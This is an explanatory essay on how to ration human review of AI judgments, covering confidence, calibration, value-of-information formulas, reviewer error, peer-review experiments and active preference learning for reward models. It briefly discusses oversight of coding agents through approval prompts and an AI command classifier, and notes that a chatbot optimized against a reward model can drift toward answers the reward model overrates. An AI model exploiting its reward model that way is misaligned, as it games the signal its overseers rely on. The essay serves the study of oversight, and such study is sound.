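# Should Scarce Human Oversight Go Mainly to Cases Evaluators Can Barely Distinguish?

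## What are close cases, and why must human review be rationed?

Human oversight of AI consists largely of people judging what AI systems produce, for example by deciding whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. AI systems produce far more than people can judge. Suppose a company wants to know which of two versions of its chatbot answers better. It puts 10,000 questions to both versions, and an AI judge (a language model that rates or compares outputs) picks the better answer in each pair. At five minutes a pair, checking all 10,000 verdicts by hand would take about 830 hours. The company can pay for only 42 hours, enough to check 500 verdicts, so it has to decide which 500 to check.

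The shortage of human review is unlikely to go away by itself. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, point out that outputs get longer and more complex with every generation of models, so each check takes more work. Cheap AI judges help only in part, because they also generate scores, flags and exceptions that somebody has to read. Human attention may therefore move rather than disappear, according to *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026).

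The company might naturally have people review the verdicts the judge was least sure about. How well that works depends first on what the company wants the judgments for.

### Training, evaluation and deployment

Training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a question, two answers, and a label that records which answer somebody preferred. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the question was whether the model knew who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check. The rater preferred the second answer. Developers collect such pairs because most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

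Developers usually use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how well people would like it. They then adjust the chatbot so that it produces answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the chatbot's earlier version as the baseline. Either way, a label changes how the system treats questions that no rater has seen, so its value in training depends on how much the system learns from it about other cases.

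In an evaluation, by contrast, the company with two chatbots wants a single number, the share of questions on which the new version wins, so no individual verdict matters much. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a judge that errs mostly in one direction, for instance by favouring longer answers, makes the number misleading.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to spend a fixed budget on this kind of task. Their method starts from the AI rating of every item. If a person has also rated the item, it adds a correction equal to the human rating minus the AI rating, all divided by the item's chance of human review. A reviewed item that had a one-in-ten chance of review therefore represents ten like it. The best policy makes review more likely where the AI rater's expected error is larger, and above some threshold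 people rate every item. But every item must have some chance of review, because otherwise the AI rater's mistakes on items of that kind would remain in the average uncorrected. A theorem in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives a similar result for ranking models, where human sampling could dwindle to zero only if the judge were perfect.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was built to ask its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably harmless, but users who approve nearly all of them may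 no longer be reading them. Reviewing every command also becomes the bottleneck when an agent works for hours or several agents work at once, as Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* notes. On most paid plans, an AI classifier now reviews the commands by default.

The value of a human check on a command is the harm it prevents, and the harm from one deleted production database can outweigh the benefit of thousands of correct approvals. So 500 reviews that would greatly improve a reward model could be a poor choice for estimating a win rate, and a worse one for stopping a dangerous command.

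### Margins, confidence, and two ways to be good at doubting

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When the two scores are equal, the exponent is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is 1/2. A gap of 0.1 between the scores gives 52.5%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on this gap, called the margin, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same probability as scores of 2 and 1.

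An evaluator can be a person, a reward model or an AI judge. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its own verdict being right. An AI judge often gives a verdict without scores, but one can still estimate its confidence by asking it how sure it is, or by asking it the same question several times and counting how often the verdict is the same. Shi and colleagues tried both methods. A close case is a judgment in which the evaluator has low confidence or barely prefers one option.

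That definition describes the evaluator's state, so a case can be close even if one answer is better than the other. A reward model can give two answers nearly the same score because they are equally good, or because its training did not prepare it to distinguish them.

Confidence helps in choosing cases to review only if it tracks error, which it can do in two senses. The first is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right. Of 100 verdicts that a well-calibrated judge gives at 70% confidence, about 70 are right. The second is whether confidence tends to be lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones. Suppose the company's judge gives 80% confidence to each of its 10,000 verdicts, and 8,000 of them are right. The judge is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the company pick 500 verdicts to check, because it is the same for all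 10,000. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) treats the distinction between getting the average error rate right and identifying individual errors as critical.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, an ability this judge lacks. Following *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), we can read AUROC as the probability that a randomly drawn right verdict carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A judge whose confidence is always higher when it is right scores 1, and a judge whose confidence carries no information about whether it is right scores 0.5.

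Suppose an evaluator gives three right verdicts, with confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones, with confidences of 70% and 50%. Matching each right verdict with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in five of them, all except the pair with 60% for the right verdict and 70% for the wrong one. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the company scales down an overconfident judge's confidences without changing their order, calibration may improve a good deal, but the list of the 500 least certain verdicts stays the same. Calibration affects selection when the company uses a fixed threshold, such as sending people every verdict below 70%. If the judge is overconfident, people might then receive almost no verdicts to review.

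### Why a case is close

The simplest reason a case is close is that the options really are almost equal in quality. For example, two answers might give the same correct date for a treaty and explain it equally well in slightly different words. The plain Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties, so one option must win even when each has a 50% chance. An older extension by Rao and Kupper, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies to chatbots, adds a threshold. When the gap between two scores is smaller than the threshold, the judge cannot tell the options apart and the result is a tie.

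But a judge can also fail to distinguish two options that differ greatly in quality. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of them because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. A reader who cannot follow the algebra may see little difference between one of these manuscripts and a sound one. The case is close only because of the reader's limited ability, and a better reader would see which manuscript is wrong.

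Raters sometimes disagree because they want different things, not because any of them missed something. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted split votes in two collections of human preference labels by cause. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and raters chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Preferring one length over the other is a matter of taste. Another user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer listed some, and the other said that physical discipline is not acceptable. Raters who split over those two answers may well disagree about how people should treat animals, and reading the answers more carefully won't make them agree.

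Two answers may also be hard to compare because the request is ambiguous. In another of their examples, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself, in the first person, as a robust and scalable server. The other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Each is a fair reading of the request. The user knows which one they meant, and one more question would be enough to find out.

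These causes overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which sorts the sources of rater disagreement into the data, the task and the rater, notes that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. A split vote caused by a vague question can therefore be mistaken for a conflict of values, or vice versa.

A confidence score combines all of this into one number. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates two parts of it, reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, which more information would remove, and irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty, which would remain. Suppose an AI judge predicts, for each of two pairs of answers, a 50% chance that a randomly chosen rater will prefer answer A. For the first pair, the judge has evidence that raters split evenly. For the second, it has evidence that all raters agree, but none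 about which answer they prefer. Entropy, the usual measure of total uncertainty, is one bit for both pairs. More labels would not reduce the uncertainty about the first pair, which is all irreducible, while a single label would remove the uncertainty about the second, which is all reducible. A rule that ranks cases by total uncertainty gives both pairs the same priority for human review.

### The proposal and the trouble with it

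Lail's paper opens with the simplest form of the proposal: "Experts should label only where it is least sure", where "it" is the AI judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives a working version called confidence-based routing, which accepts the AI's rating when its confidence is high and asks people otherwise. A similar method used in training, uncertainty sampling, requests labels for the examples a model is least sure about.

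There is a good case for reviewing mainly the doubtful verdicts. Suppose the company's AI judge is well calibrated, with a confidence of 55% in 500 of its verdicts and 99% in the other 9,500. About 225 of the 500 doubtful verdicts are wrong, and reviewers who can tell right from wrong will correct all of them. If they instead checked 500 verdicts drawn at random from all 10,000, they would find about 16 errors, and if they checked 500 of the confident verdicts, about 5. Selecting the doubtful verdicts also takes almost no extra work, since the judge supplies its confidence with each verdict. In its strongest form, the proposal gives these cases most of the human reviews rather than all of them, and only where people judge them better than the AI does. That condition matters because, as Jain and colleagues observe, handing cases to people can raise accuracy only if people are more accurate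 than the AI on those cases.

This arithmetic counts all 225 corrections equally, but the value of a review depends on how much is lost when the verdict is wrong. In a near-tie, that loss is close to nothing. If most of the doubtful verdicts concern true near-ties, the reviewers will have spent 42 hours replacing some answers with others that are about as good.

It also assumes that reviewers can decide cases the judge could not. If a reviewer can't follow the algebra either, they will guess too. Where raters disagree about the treatment of pets, the verdict will depend on which rater gets the case, and the company will still record it as a correction.

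The most serious doubt about sending all the reviews to the doubtful verdicts is that nobody checks the other 9,500. Even if the judge is perfectly calibrated, about 95 of those are confident errors, meaning wrong verdicts given with high confidence. If the judge is right only 95% of the time when its confidence is 99%, there are 475, more than twice as many errors as the reviewers could find among the doubtful cases. Confident errors can also have a systematic cause. Liu and colleagues explain that when developers optimize a chatbot against a reward model, the chatbot can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. Because those answers get high scores, they can beat ordinary answers by a wide margin, and a rule that selects only narrow margins for review will miss them.

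## When is a close call worth the cost of a review?

In the "Fashion and Style" section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described a paradox he named after his associate Edward Fredkin. The more evenly matched two options seem, the harder it can be to choose between them, even though the choice matters correspondingly less. Someone who agonizes for an hour over two nearly identical chairs gains very little from the hour. A company that spends its 42 hours of human review on the closest comparisons may be making the same mistake.

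Minsky's remedy is to stop reasoning once we are fairly sure more thought would be wasted, and to make the arbitrary choice the same way we made it last time. The harder the decision, the more effort this saves. The company's equivalent would be to keep whatever verdict the AI judge happened to give.

But options can seem equally good either because they are or because the evaluator can't see a large difference between them. The paradox's conclusion, that the choice matters little, follows only in the first case. Two answers that give the same correct date for a treaty are equally good, so it matters little which one is chosen. A flawed proof and a sound one also seem equally good to a reader who can't follow the algebra, but the choice between them may matter a great deal.

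In *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) defend spending more time on close choices. If a person's estimates of value are noisy and thinking improves them, more thought has a good chance of changing a close choice but little chance of changing a lopsided one. They timed 712 people making 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. People took longer when the options were closer in value, and the gap in value explained 54% of the variation in average decision time across the choices.

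This fits the theory that people spend time where it is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the extra time helped, because the experiment did not measure whether slower answers were better. Difficulty may slow people down regardless of the stakes. Chabris and colleagues mention that people also slow down when judging which of two similar lines is longer, and the similarity needn't change the value of a right answer.

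There are good arguments both for and against reviewing close calls. They rest on different assumptions about how much the evaluator doesn't know, which we can quantify.

### The value of a perfect review

Let D be the quality of answer A minus the quality of answer B. We can represent the evaluator's uncertainty about D as a bell curve (a normal distribution). Its mean, m, is the evaluator's best guess at D, and its standard deviation, s, measures how far off that guess might be. If m is positive, the evaluator prefers A, and its confidence is the probability that D is above zero, which is Φ(m/s). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

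Without a review, the company picks A and on average does better by m than if it had picked B. Suppose a perfect review would reveal D. The company would then pick A when D is positive, gaining D over B, and would pick B otherwise, gaining nothing over B. The average gain is m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s), where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. Subtracting the m that the company would have had anyway leaves the value of the review:

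value = s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s)

The bars around m make the formula work when the evaluator prefers B. The most the company should ever pay for the review is the result multiplied by the stakes, meaning what one unit of quality is worth in money in that case.

The same number has a simpler reading. It equals the chance that the evaluator's verdict is wrong, multiplied by the average loss when it is wrong. Three cases show how the two factors can come apart:

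| Belief about the difference | Confidence | Average loss if wrong | Value of a perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0, s = 0.1 | 50% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| m = 0, s = 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| m = 1, s = 1 | 84% | 0.53 | 0.08 |

In the first two cases, the evaluator's confidence in its verdict is 50%. A review is worth ten times as much in the second case, where the difference in quality could be large, as in the first, where the answers are known to be almost equal. In the third case the evaluator is 84% confident, yet a review is worth twice as much as in the first. A company that ranked these cases by confidence alone would wrongly review the first case before the third.

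Dividing the value by s leaves a number that depends only on confidence. It is 0.40 at 50% confidence, 0.20 at 69%, 0.08 at 84%, 0.02 at 95% and 0.003 at 99%. If s and the stakes are the same in every case, reviewing the least confident verdicts first is therefore exactly right. Because the number falls so fast, confidence can be a decent guide even when s and the stakes vary somewhat. A verdict at 95% confidence should be reviewed before one at 50% only if s times the stakes is at least about 19 times as large, and a verdict at 99% only if it is at least about 118 times as large.

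A programming agent's commands can easily differ greatly in importance, though chatbot answers to everyday questions may seldom do so. Suppose a classifier is 99% sure that a command is harmless, but the harm would cost $10,000 if it occurred. A check that always caught the harm would prevent an average loss of $100. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and takes five minutes, the check costs $2.50. It would not be worth spending the same $2.50 on a choice between two variable names, even if the classifier were split 50/50 on which was better.

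### When confidence gives the right order

Suppose the company only cares how many of its 10,000 verdicts are right. Every error is then equally bad, and the value of a perfect review equals the chance that the verdict is wrong. If the judge's confidence is calibrated, the company can do no better than to review the least confident verdicts first. Counting the judge's 225 corrected errors as equal relied on the assumption that all errors are equally bad. Any experiment that scores a review policy by accuracy relies on it too, so a good result doesn't show whether the policy corrected the errors that mattered.

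In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) identifies another case in which uncertainty and value coincide. He studies algorithms that must choose which computations to run before they return an answer, much like choosing which reviews to request before settling on a verdict. Suppose the answer is a probability forecast, penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. The value of an observation then equals the entropy it is expected to remove, so someone who wants good probabilities for their own sake should make observations where uncertainty is greatest.

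For most other purposes the two can diverge without limit, and Tuisov proves it with a small example. Someone has to guess the outcomes of a fair coin toss and an event with a 10% chance. A wrong guess about the coin means a loss of 0.02, and a wrong guess about the event means a loss of 1. Learning how the coin landed removes one bit of entropy, while learning about the event removes only about 0.47 bits. But learning about the coin reduces the expected loss by 0.01 (half of 0.02), and learning about the event reduces it by 0.10. A rule that selects whatever removes the most entropy picks the coin and gets a tenth of the available value. That fraction can be made arbitrarily small by lowering the loss for a wrong guess about the coin.

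Tuisov shows that when losses are capped, an observation that carries very little information can't be worth much. So low uncertainty can be a fair reason to skip a review where nothing terrible could happen, but high uncertainty is never enough by itself to justify a review.

All of this assumes that the evaluator's stated confidence is accurate. If it reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, the formula will greatly understate the value of reviewing its confident verdicts. The formula can't be used to detect this error, which is one reason for random audits, in which humans review cases chosen by chance.

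The formula also needs s, which neither an AI judge's confidence nor a reward model's margin supplies. Two answers that both score 7 have m = 0 whether s is 0.1 or 1. The company could estimate s from its earlier reviews, using how far apart people rated the two answers after checking them. If close calls about treaty dates nearly always turned out to be ties, and those about proofs often turned out to be large errors, the next review should go to a proof.

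### Reviewers who also make mistakes

Reviewers make mistakes, and those mistakes matter most where the difference is small. Tuisov gives the general rule for valuing an imperfect observation. Its value is a standard quantity called the knowledge gradient, which is the expected value of the best option after the observation minus the value of the best option before it. With bell-curve beliefs, the formula above still applies, but s shrinks to s²/√(s² + n²), where n is the standard deviation of the error in the reviewer's reading of the difference.

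If n is 1 in all three cases, the value of a review falls from 0.40 to 0.28 in the second, where the difference could be large and the evaluator had no information about it. In the third, where the evaluator's confidence was 84%, it falls from 0.083 to 0.025. In the near-tie, it falls by nine tenths, from 0.04 to 0.004. The reviewer's error is now ten times the typical difference, so the company should hardly change its mind whatever the reviewer reports. A reviewer who can't follow the algebra at all has a very large n, so their review is worth nothing even if the two proofs differ greatly.

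The obvious answer is to ask more than one reviewer. Suppose each is right with probability 0.5 + ε and votes independently of the others. Among n voters (n now counts people), the expected share of right votes is 0.5 + ε. When ε is small, the standard deviation of that share is about 1/(2√n). The majority goes wrong if the share falls below one half, that is, if it falls short of its expected value by more than ε. A bell curve has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. A 95% chance of a correct majority therefore requires

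ε = 1.645/(2√n), which gives n ≈ 2.7/(4ε²)

If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, ε is 0.2 and the company needs about 17 votes, which take nearly an hour and a half at five minutes each. If each reviewer is right 55% of the time, ε is 0.05 and the company needs about 270 votes. Those would take more than 22 hours, so one comparison would use more than half of the company's budget.

And the comparison that costs most to settle is the one that matters least. For small gaps, ε is roughly proportional to the difference in quality that the reviewers are trying to see. Cut the difference to a quarter and the number of votes goes up 16 times, while the benefit of choosing correctly falls to a quarter. Each vote then buys about one sixty-fourth as much quality as before. This is Fredkin's paradox with a price attached. (It's also the optimistic version, since reviewers who share a misconception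 do not err independently, and adding more of them may not help.)

The company can buy a few votes first to see whether it is facing a near-tie. A split of nine to eight among 17 reviewers is about four times as likely if all of them are guessing as it is if each has a 70% chance of being right. After a result like that, an 18th vote is probably not worth buying. The reviewers may be guessing because the answers are equally good or because none of them understands the subject, and in both cases another reviewer of the same kind won't help much.

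### When a small difference is worth settling

So far the loss from a wrong verdict has grown in step with the difference in quality. With a pass/fail threshold, a small difference in quality can cause a large loss. Suppose a machine needs an answer within 10 milliseconds. A program that takes 10.1 milliseconds is hardly slower than one that takes 9.9, but it is useless. D in the formula should therefore measure the difference in value rather than the difference in speed.

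A small error near the threshold can still be a large loss for some of the people affected, though. On a ten-point scale that some machine learning conferences have used for submitted papers, a 5 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and a 6 marginally above it. If the conference accepts a paper that deserved 5.4 and rejects one that deserved 5.6, its readers lose very little, but the rejected author loses a publication. The conference should not spend much reviewing time on such a case if it considers only its readers, but perhaps it should if it owes its authors a fair hearing.

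A small difference can also be worth settling when the choice will apply many times. If one unit of quality is worth one cent per conversation, a perfect review of the near-tie in the table is worth 0.04 cents, so it isn't worth paying $2.50 for. But if the company is choosing between two opening messages and will use the winner in ten million conversations, the same review is worth $4,000, which might justify even a large panel.

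This only works when one verdict applies to all ten million uses. If the ten million near-ties are on different questions, each would need its own review, and each review would add very little value.

Minsky has an example that looks similar. He observes that the side of the road a car drives on matters only when there are other cars. Drivers all need to use the same side, but it hardly matters which, so a society could settle it with one coin toss and no expert review. Some choices about an AI system's behaviour are probably like this, such as whether it writes dates with the day or the month first. They need a consistent rule, and studying them more closely would add little.

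A fixed rule is risky when the verdicts train a later model. If the company breaks every near-tie in favour of the longer answer, each verdict is harmless, but together they teach the model that longer is better. Breaking ties at random would avoid this bias, but it would not settle what, if anything, a model learns from close comparisons.

### Importance and remaining uncertainty in peer review

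Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested a rule that weighs both importance and uncertainty. They used 3,408 papers submitted in 2019 and 2021 to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. A language model scored every paper on ten aspects of a review, including the rigour of the evidence, originality, clarity and ethics. They asked which aspects a person should also score to predict the average overall score that the paper's human reviewers gave it.

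When asked for an overall score, GPT-5-mini missed by 1.9 points on average. A statistical model fitted to its scores on ten separate aspects reduced the error to about 0.7, and adding a human score for one well-chosen aspect reduced it to below 0.55. With GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1, adding human scores for two or three aspects matched the accuracy of a model that used human scores for all ten and no AI scores, so 20–30% of the human input gave about the same accuracy. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores were less accurate, it took four or five.

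The rule that chose the aspects starts with the variance in an aspect's human score that the AI's scores can't predict. It multiplies this leftover variance by the square of the weight that the unpredicted part carries in the overall score. Suppose the leftover variance is 0.04 for clarity and 0.02 for rigour, and the weights are 0.5 and 3. Clarity then gets 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, and rigour gets 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. A person's time is therefore much better spent on rigour, even though the AI is worse at predicting what people will think of the clarity.

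Both factors are needed, because asking a person adds nothing if the AI already predicts the human score perfectly or if the aspect has no bearing on the overall score. The stakes and s play similar roles in the value of a review. But m has no counterpart here, because the task is to estimate a number, and there is no choice between two options for a review to overturn. So when a company wants an estimate such as a win rate, a case deserves no extra attention merely for being close.

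Tan and colleagues also tested each half of the idea separately. One rule sent people to the aspects where they were expected to disagree most with the AI, and another chose aspects by weight alone. Both did worse than the combined rules, which estimated how much a human score would improve the prediction. In one comparison, using GPT-5-mini's scores and averaging over budgets of up to five aspects, the error was 0.60 points for the weight-only rule and 0.52 for the best combined rule. The gap was wider with Gemini's scores, at 0.71 against 0.56. The combined rules most often picked rigour and originality.

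The saving in human effort is less certain than the saving in human input. Tan and colleagues had a language model extract the aspect scores from complete reviews that people had already written, which they call an offline approximation. No reviewer was asked to judge two aspects and ignore the other eight. A reviewer who judges only a paper's rigour still has to read most of the paper, so 20–30% of the input might well take more than 20–30% of the time. The target was also the reviewers' own overall score, which a method can predict well without finding the errors that all the reviewers missed.

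Tan and colleagues found that a rule that chose different aspects for each paper, based on the AI's scores for it, did worse than a rule that chose the same aspects for every paper. The error was 0.54 against 0.52 on GPT-5-mini's scores, although in principle the first rule should do better because it can use everything the second uses and more. They attribute the result to the sample, which was too small to estimate reliably what a human judgment would add in each case. A company with a few thousand past reviews may have the same problem, and might do better to work out which kinds of question deserve human attention than to score every verdict separately.

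## Do close comparisons teach a model more than others?

A near-tie that doesn't justify a $2.50 check on its own might still be worth labelling for training if the label improved a reward model's scores on thousands of other pairs. Uncertainty sampling assumes that labels on close comparisons improve the model more than most other labels do.

### How uncertainty sampling works

A program that sorts customers' emails into billing, delivery and faults might start by learning from a few hundred emails that people have labelled. It then gives every unlabelled email a probability for each category. People label the emails whose predicted categories are least certain, the program learns from those too, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. The method is decades old, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) cites a 1995 paper by David Lewis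 on training text classifiers.

"Least sure" can mean several things. The least-confidence rule picks the email whose most likely category has the lowest probability. The margin rule picks the email with the smallest gap between its two most likely categories. The entropy rule takes all the categories into account and picks the email whose probabilities are most evenly spread. Each of these emails is the first choice of a different rule:

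| Email | Billing | Delivery | Fault | First choice of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 43% | 12% | Least confidence |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0% | Margin |
| C | 48% | 26% | 26% | Entropy |

A has the lowest top probability, and B's two leading categories are tied. C has the highest entropy, at 1.52 bits compared with 1.41 for A and 1 for B, because both of its less likely categories are still fairly probable.

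A comparison between two answers has only two possible results, so if one answer has a probability p of winning, the other has 1 − p. All three uncertainty sampling rules therefore select the pairs nearest to 50% for labelling first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those are the pairs whose answers have the closest scores.

But we can't tell from how close a comparison is whether a label would help. In Lail's example, a judge predicts 50% both for a pair on which raters split evenly and for one on which they all agree. We can often distinguish the two pairs by using an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task separately.

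Say the company trains four reward models, each on a different random part of its labels. For the first pair, all four predict 50%. For the second, two predict 10% and two predict 90%. The average is 50% in both cases. The usual measure of disagreement takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. That gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the second. A small change in the training data reversed the prediction for the second pair, so the existing labels don't determine the prediction, and a new label might.

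An ensemble can still miss reducible uncertainty. Four models that have learned nothing relevant may all predict 50%, and four that have all learned to prefer longer answers will agree on the longer one even when it is wrong. Disagreement among the models is good evidence that more labels would help, but agreement is weaker evidence that they wouldn't.

### How much one comparison can teach

For a simple kind of reward model, we can calculate how much a label teaches. The model represents each answer as a list of numbers, called features, and scores the answer by taking a weighted sum of them. In practice, the features usually come from inside a language model and have no plain meaning. Learning what people like means learning the weights.

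Suppose one feature measures how detailed an answer is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company knows every weight except that one. Let p be the probability that raters prefer the first answer, and let z be the difference in detail between the two answers. The information that one label carries about the missing weight is

information = p(1 − p) × z²

Statisticians call this the Fisher information. The amounts add up over independent labels, and the standard error of the estimated weight is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

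The first factor favours close comparisons. It falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%, because a predictable label provides little information. The second factor often counts against close comparisons. If two answers are equally detailed, a rater's choice can't depend on detail, so it can't show how much raters value detail.

If two answers give the same date for a treaty in slightly different words, differ in detail by 0.2, and split raters evenly, one label provides 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 units of information. If a full answer and a bare one differ by 1 and 90% of raters prefer the full answer, one label provides 0.09 × 1 = 0.09 units, nine times as much. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes 4 units, so the company would need about 400 labels of the first kind or about 44 of the second.

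Some close comparisons are very informative, though. If one answer is far more detailed but also rude, and raters split evenly between the two, then p is 0.5, z is 1, and a label carries 0.25 units. Such a label shows how much rudeness people will accept for more detail. So a close comparison can teach the model a lot if the answers differ greatly, but not if they are nearly the same.

If the answers differ only in how detailed they are, the best comparison has a wide margin. The margin x is then the weight times z, so for a given weight the information is proportional to x² × p(1 − p). This is largest when x is about 2.4, where about 92% of raters prefer the same answer.

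### Rules that use more than closeness

With many unknown weights, a label is most informative when it bears on weights that earlier labels left uncertain. After a hundred comparisons between answers that differ in how detailed they are, another adds little, but the first between answers that differ in politeness may add a lot. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) builds a selection rule on this principle. The rule adds up the information from all past comparisons, then picks the question and two answers whose difference in score is most uncertain given the labels so far, whether or not the comparison looks close.

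They also proved that random selection can fail badly. In their example, all but one of a large number of questions depend on the same feature, and the last depends mostly on another. With 1,000 questions and 50 labels chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that the model learns only about the first feature. It then ranks the answers to the last question the wrong way round, with 99.9% confidence, although 99.9% of raters would disagree. The last question is far from a close comparison, but it is worth labelling because no similar question has been labelled yet.

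Under their rule, by contrast, the worst loss from picking an inferior answer shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, so quadrupling the labels halves the loss. The rule also did better than random selection in experiments with GPT-2 and Gemma-2B, both very small models by today's standards.

Zhao and Jun make a more direct argument for close calls. They want the reward model to pick the right winner in every pair. For each pair, they calculate an interval that probably contains the true margin. For example, three pairs might have estimated margins of 3 ± 2, 0.2 ± 0.5 and 0 ± 0.1. The rule of Das and colleagues would pick the first, because its interval is the widest. But that interval lies entirely above zero, so the winner is already known. Uncertainty sampling would pick the third, because its estimated margin is the smallest, although the true margin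 is almost certainly tiny. Zhao and Jun subtract the size of the estimated margin from the half-width of the interval, which gives −1, 0.3 and 0.1, and pick the second pair because its result is the highest.

In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based only on the width of the intervals. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and a label on one gives no information about the others. The margin is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the other. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the width-based rule needs about 10,000 labels to find every winner, because it spreads them almost evenly across the pairs until the closest pair is settled. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 200.

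About half of those 200 labels go to a single pair on which raters split 52.5% to 47.5%, where a wrong verdict would do the least harm. A company willing to leave that pair undecided would need only about 100 labels and could use the simpler rule. Zhao and Jun reply, in effect, that a reward model has to rank all the answers, not just find the best one. That is a good reason to care about every pair, but it doesn't justify giving a tiny difference as much weight as a large one.

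Their experiments support the combined rule more than plain uncertainty sampling. They used human preference labels from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with features from a small language model whose weights they kept fixed. They compared their rule with five others, including random selection, uncertainty sampling and the rule of Das and colleagues, requesting 50 labels at a time and averaging over 50 runs. Their rule was consistently the most accurate on new pairs. Uncertainty sampling was less accurate at first, probably because a model trained on few labels is poor at identifying close comparisons, but it later nearly matched their rule.

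They then had each reward model choose the best of eight answers to 1,000 new questions. Two larger reward models gave higher average scores to the answers chosen with the help of their rule than to those of any rival, though some differences were within the margin of error.

Uncertainty sampling did significantly worse than every other method in an artificial test by Zhao and Jun. The test had 100 comparisons with 15 features. Sixty had large margins and varied widely, while the other 40 had tiny margins and differed in much the same way. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting from the 40, so the model learned little about most of the features, and its predictions for many easy comparisons remained uncertain. Zhao and Jun designed the test to be hard, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real data. But a company that labels its 500 closest pairs could make the same mistake if most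 of them come from one confusing topic.

### When random choice does as well

These experiments trained only the part of a reward model that turns features into scores. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained chatbots with an online version of DPO. The chatbot writes several answers to each question, an AI judge labels some pairs of them, and the chatbot learns from those labels before writing more. The paper compared random selection of pairs with a method that looks for informative ones, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters.

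The win rate is how often a trained model's answers beat those of the same model before DPO. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of model, judge and dataset. With GPT-5 as the judge and the largest of the four models, its win rate was 54.7%, against 49.0% for active selection. With some other judges, the two methods did not clearly differ.

Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, with one cycle of writing answers, choosing pairs and training taking 181 seconds instead of 9. That is a serious objection when an AI judge supplies the labels almost for free, but it matters much less when people supply them, since three minutes of computing probably costs less than one five-minute review. With human labels, the bigger problem is that active selection didn't reliably produce a better model.

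Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers are varied enough for a random sample to cover what it needs to learn. That may well be right, but the study doesn't test close comparisons directly. Its method first picks the questions on which the model's answers are least predictable. Among the answers to those questions, it then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The implicit reward is the score that DPO in effect gives an answer:

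implicit reward = β × log(probability of the answer now / probability before DPO)

Here β is a constant the developer sets. A large difference in implicit reward means the model clearly favours one answer. So the second step is almost the opposite of uncertainty sampling, and the result doesn't show how well the closest pairs would have worked.

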